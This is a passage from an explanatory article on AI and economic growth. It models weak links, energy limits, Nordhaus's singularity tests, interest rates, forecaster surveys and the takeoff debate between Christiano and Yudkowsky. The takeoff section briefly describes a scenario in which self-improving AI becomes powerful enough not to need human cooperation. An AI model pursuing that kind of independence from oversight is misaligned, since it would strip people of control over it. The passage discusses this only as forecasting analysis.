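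The other reason is that AI may be more general than earlier machines. A combine harvester can't learn to wire a house, but a general-purpose robot might learn both jobs. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In that case σ between human and machine tasks would soon stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy. Jones and Tonetti assume no such break in their slow scenario. Their data on automation could hardly show one, since the data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry.

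Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to how much they think weak links limit growth. Both sides can accept the same equations and still disagree about how soon machines will be able to do tasks such as rewiring an old building.

### Regulation, experiments and physical work

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI debated such obstacles in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Clancy expected the tasks that resist automation to hold back the rest. Many discoveries depend on experiments and on building things, which take time however capable the researcher is, and laws and institutions adapt slowly. Besiroglu answered that AI able to replace human labour broadly could do the experimental and physical work too, and that the enormous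 potential profits would give companies and governments strong reasons to remove obstacles.

The formula for one-off gains also gives a rough idea of how much experiments matter. Suppose thinking makes up 60% of the cost of research and experiments make up the rest. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive thinking would raise research output 2.5-fold, and with σ = 0.3 only 1.5-fold. A growing economy can pay for more laboratories, however, so the cost of experiments doesn't limit research forever. The time experiments take is harder to reduce. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many others run alongside it, and it lengthens what Ord calls the generation time.

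Computing power is the main experimental input to AI research. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how well it can replace researchers' labour range from not at all to easily. This is one reason people disagree widely about whether software progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware.

Physical work is the largest category in which machines still lag. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients at night, running kindergartens and playing professional sport for at least several decades. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a robot car won the US defence agency DARPA's desert race in 2005. But not all of these jobs are weak links in the loop that drives growth. A factory that builds robots needs electricians, but no kindergarten teachers or athletes. If people kept only the jobs in which customers want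 a human, machine output could accelerate while GDP growth slowed, because most spending would go to human services.

A law that reserves an essential task for people creates a weak link, just as a technical obstacle would, even if a machine could do the work. If every country kept such a law forever, the economy would follow the first row of the table of endings. If the law merely delayed automation, it would only postpone a singularity. If one large country allowed the automation, growth could accelerate there, which would pressure others to follow. The strength of this barrier depends more on politics than on anything in a growth model.

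In Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil examined nine objections to explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how much physical bottlenecks will limit growth. An obstacle that rules out a singularity may still allow growth of 30% a year.

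### Land and other fixed resources

Even if machines did all the work, they would need land and minerals. Suppose that a resource in fixed supply accounts for 5% of income and machines for the other 95%. If the stock of machines doubles, output rises by slightly less than double, so adding machines alone can't sustain growth. Improving technology can make up the shortfall. On a steady path, machines and output grow at the same rate g, and

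g = growth of technology + 0.95·g

so g is 20 times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, output settles at 20% a year. The fixed resource thus turns what would have been double-exponential growth into a merely faster exponential.

The result changes if machines also do the research. By the condition for partial automation, growth is hyperbolic when r·f + α exceeds 1. If research is fully automated (f = 1), with r = 0.32 and α = 0.95, the sum is 1.27. A fixed resource would then prevent hyperbolic growth only if its share of income were above about 32%.

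The resource's share could reach that level. The calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the resource and machines equals 1, which keeps the share constant. If σ is below 1, the resource becomes a weak link, and its share rises as machines become abundant. If technology grows 1% a year, output can grow only 5% a year when the share is 20%, and 2% when it is 50%. Technology that specifically saves the scarce resource, for example by raising crop yields per hectare, would counteract the rise in its share.

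### Energy, heat and finite matter

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. A hundredfold increase would release about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Energy use would reach that level in about 156 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in less than 18 years if it grew by 30%.

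This limit applies to heat released on Earth rather than to economic output. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear or fossil power because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times present energy use, enough for about 13 doublings. Output can also grow faster than energy use if production becomes more efficient. Industry could eventually move into space, where the Sun's total power would allow about 44 doublings of energy use.

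If a civilisation expands beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits its growth. The volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Finite matter would also limit ordinary growth. At 3% a year, output would multiply by 10^68 in about 5,300 years. The Milky Way contains roughly that many atoms, so each would have to support an economy as large as today's. Finite resources therefore rule out both a singularity and permanent exponential growth, so we can't use them to predict which shape growth will follow over the next century.

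For a hyperbolic model, the useful question is how much growth could occur before some omitted limit takes over. Suppose energy use can rise a hundredfold and output per unit of energy tenfold, so that output can rise a thousandfold. An economy that starts at 3% growth would reach that ceiling as follows:

| Feedback B | Years until output is 1,000 times larger | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
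| 0 (exponential) | 230 | 3% |
| 0.24 (production and research both automated, r = 0.32) | 112 | 16% |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 59 | 134% |

With B = 0.24, growth would be hyperbolic throughout, but the economy would reach the ceiling before growth became explosive. The starting growth rate matters as much as the feedback. If automation first raised growth to 20% a year, the same B would bring the economy to the ceiling in about 17 years, with growth by then at about 105% a year, unless the time needed to build new factories and power stations capped growth earlier.

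## Whether an acceleration would show in advance, and what people expect

Growth on a hyperbolic path can look ordinary for decades. With B = 0.55 and a starting rate of 3%, growth reaches only 3.6% after ten years and 4.5% after twenty. US growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year, so even a five-year average is uncertain by almost a point. For the first fifteen years or so, it would be hard to tell this path from steady 3% growth using output figures. Economists have therefore looked for earlier signs, mainly in the share of the economy's work done by capital.

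### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known tests come from William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, modelled an economy that produces goods with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. (The journal version followed in 2021.) In his main example the amount of labour is fixed and capital improves by 10% a year. The elasticity of substitution σ between them is 1.25, so firms replace workers as computing gets cheaper, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, and the growth rate approaches

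g = h + s·c·e^(h·t)

where h is the yearly improvement in capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and c is a constant. Growth keeps rising although innovation is steady, as it does whenever steadily improving machines build more machines. Once the second term dominates, the growth rate doubles about every seven years.

This growth is double-exponential, but Nordhaus still calls it a singularity. To date it, he defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, so his term refers to the speed of growth, not the shape of its curve. In his simulation, growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages take off too, because even a tiny share of such fast-growing output is soon worth a lot.

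Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching acceleration and looked for them in US data up to about 2015:

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, and it would reach 80% around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio has slowly fallen |
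| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but 80% is over a century away |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth outside IT | No |

The 80% mark matters because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. Four tests are negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones imply a date many decades away.

The result for capital's share is closer to Nordhaus's model than it may appear. In his simulated economy, if capital starts with 35% of income and grows by 2% a year, its share initially rises by about half a point a year. The US share has risen almost that fast since 2000, though Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the increase. On this measure, the United States could be some 70 years from takeoff.

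All six tests describe how well existing machines replace workers. If a new kind of AI suddenly made capital a much better substitute for workers, σ would change, and extrapolating old trends would give the wrong date.

### What the data have shown since

Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusions, citing unfinished work by one of them. The supply chains for robots and computers also show little sign of machines beginning to build machines without people.

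Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, including growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both shares continued old upward trends, which the lab's method counts as evidence because it compares recent values with a forecast held flat at the 2010 level. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

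*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that US output grew by 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1%. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), credited AI with a large contribution because output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. But US labour productivity grew at a similar pace for about ten years around 2000, and no lasting acceleration followed.

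Official figures may also miss some growth. Epoch AI's report *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. That gap is too small to change the overall picture, but it could reach 2 points by 2028, and correcting for it would then nearly double measured growth.

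### An acceleration inside AI companies

An acceleration that began in AI research could be well under way before it showed up in national accounts. If a company makes its internal research software ten times better without selling anything new, GDP records little more than what the company spent on staff and computers. Trammell and Korinek caution that normal-looking economic data cannot rule out an imminent acceleration of this kind, because the theory predicts that such data would give little warning.

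Measures from inside AI companies could give an earlier signal. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 AI agent-workdays for every human workday. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that this ratio doesn't measure how much useful research the agents do, or whether the returns to research are high enough for progress to sustain itself.

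Li and colleagues then calculated how early an ideal observer could tell hyperbolic from exponential progress in AI software. In their model, improvements arrive at random, at an average rate that stays constant under exponential progress and rises by a fixed factor with each improvement under hyperbolic progress. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and the factor, and decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Their illustration sets r at 1.39 and has software initially improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months.

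| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until decision | Average time left until singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can tell whether it is accelerating with more than half of the time still left, but with a few large steps the data arrive too slowly. Real observers would need longer. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough.

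Double-exponential growth is even harder to rule out. When the observer in the first row decides, improvements are arriving 66% faster than at the start. They would be arriving 50% faster if each improvement had added a constant amount to the rate, as in double-exponential growth. An observer could therefore be confident that progress was accelerating long before knowing whether the path was hyperbolic. The delays that Ord emphasises make the inference harder, because a three-month lag before improvements come into use is enough to make the model's growth double-exponential in the long run.

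### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

AI researchers have argued for years about whether the wider economy would speed up before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Paul Christiano made the question testable in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output.

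This definition is about how gradual the change is and doesn't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth. Any smooth hyperbola with B below 2 counts as slow. With B = 0.55, the four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the one-year doubling starts. An abrupt jump to Hanson's next exponential mode would count as fast.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because many developers compete to build useful AI. Before anyone can build a system that doubles world output in a year, somebody should be able to build a somewhat worse one, which would be worth an enormous amount and would already have changed the economy.

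Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected this view in a 2021 debate with Christiano. He expected regulation and slow institutions to keep AI from raising output much until it was powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation. He also expected sharp thresholds. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in structure, but only humans developed science and industry. An AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold quickly, much as a nuclear reaction grows rapidly once each fission triggers more than one other. Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, whereas AI developers work directly on economically useful abilities and should find the intermediate stages.

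AI now does a growing amount of work inside AI companies while economic output grows at its usual pace. This fits both Yudkowsky's view and the early years of a slow takeoff, so it does not settle the argument. Growth of 10% to 20% a year without a sudden jump in AI's power would be much better evidence for Christiano. If Yudkowsky is right, no such period will come, and there will be almost no warning of the acceleration in GDP.

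### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might react earlier, because prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if many people expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so it takes a higher rate to persuade them to postpone spending. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save, which should also raise rates.

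The standard formula is

r = ρ + γ·g

where r is here the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of about 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives about 31%.

Uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. Take a 30-year bond and two possible futures. In the ordinary one, consumption grows by 2% a year throughout. In the other it grows by 2% for ten years and by 30% for the next twenty, which makes people 232 times richer. With the same ρ and γ, the rate on the bond depends as follows on the chance that people give to the fast future:

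| Chance of the fast future | Real 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

The bond pays the same in both futures, but people in the fast-growth future are 232 times richer and hardly value the payment. Its price therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary future until people are nearly certain of fast growth.

At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2% over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the ten-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Investors evidently do not think explosive growth within thirty years is close to certain. The yields are also consistent with investors giving it a 10% or 20% chance, because nobody knows to within half a percentage point what yields would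 be without AI.

Interest rates can also be a poor guide to what people believe. Government borrowing and data centre construction push rates up even if nobody expects explosive growth. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If a small group of owners will receive most of the gains, the typical saver has no reason to expect to be rich. Investors may also be wrong, and a trader who disagrees with the market about the 2040s could wait many years to profit from being right.

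Even a large rise in interest rates would be evidence of how fast people expect the economy to grow, not of whether they expect the growth to be hyperbolic or exponential. The rate on a 30-year bond depends on how rich people expect to be when it matures. Steady growth of 20% a year would make them as rich after thirty years as the fast future in the example, and so would give the same rate. Bonds of different maturities could in principle show how people expect growth to change over those thirty years, but the differences would be small compared with the effects of everything else that moves bond prices.

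### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys ask people for their expectations directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast average US GDP growth for the five years to 2030 and to 2050. They did so once with all their uncertainty about AI included, and again on the assumption of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts:

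| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, no group's median growth forecast is near 30% a year. The economists' typical 80% range for 2050 runs from 1% to 7%, and the AI experts' from 2.3% to 9.3%. The published distributions cap growth at 10%, so the extreme tail is hard to see, although some experts named much higher rates.

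These answers depend on the wording of the questions. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation or slow adoption could delay its use. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu's review, which gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. That estimate covers many more years and assumes that AI replaces labour in practice. According to the 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected AI able to do any intellectual task at human level by 2033, but that forecast is about capability and implies no particular growth rate.

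Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, lists ageing populations, trade wars and the time needed to build power plants among their other reasons. They also cited sectors where human labour remains the bottleneck, the kind of weak link that is Jones's main reason for caution. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

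Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The survey contradicts this for forecasts to 2050. Most of the variation in those forecasts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and there was more disagreement within each group than between groups. Still, the gap between economists and AI experts for 2050 widens from half a point to 1.8 points when both assume the same rapid progress. Those who expect much faster growth generally assume that AI will improve itself through high returns to software research, take over physical work soon afterwards, and spread faster than earlier technologies.

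Prominent economists have also warned of much larger effects than the median forecast implies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (July 2026) announced a statement, whose signers include sixteen Nobel laureates, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. Someone can hold that view and still give a median forecast of 2.5%, because a median does not show how bad or extreme the less likely outcomes are.

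Heads of AI companies have named higher rates. In February 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the real benchmark for AI would be world growth of 10%. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic described to Axios a possible future in which the economy grows 10% a year and a fifth of people are out of work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined growth of 20% a year for developing countries. Elon Musk gave the highest figures, writing on X in December 2025 that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. These executives profit from high expectations, and none published a model to support his figures.

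Hardly any of these forecasts address the shape of growth. A growth rate for a single year is consistent with every shape, and even two rates don't determine it. The AI experts' medians for the rapid scenario, 3.7% and then 5.3%, lie on a hyperbola with B of about 0.4 and a singularity in the early 2090s, but they fit equally well with growth that rises to 5.3% and stays there. To learn which path respondents expect, researchers would have to ask how growth changes after it has become fast, for instance whether each doubling of output would take less time than the one before.
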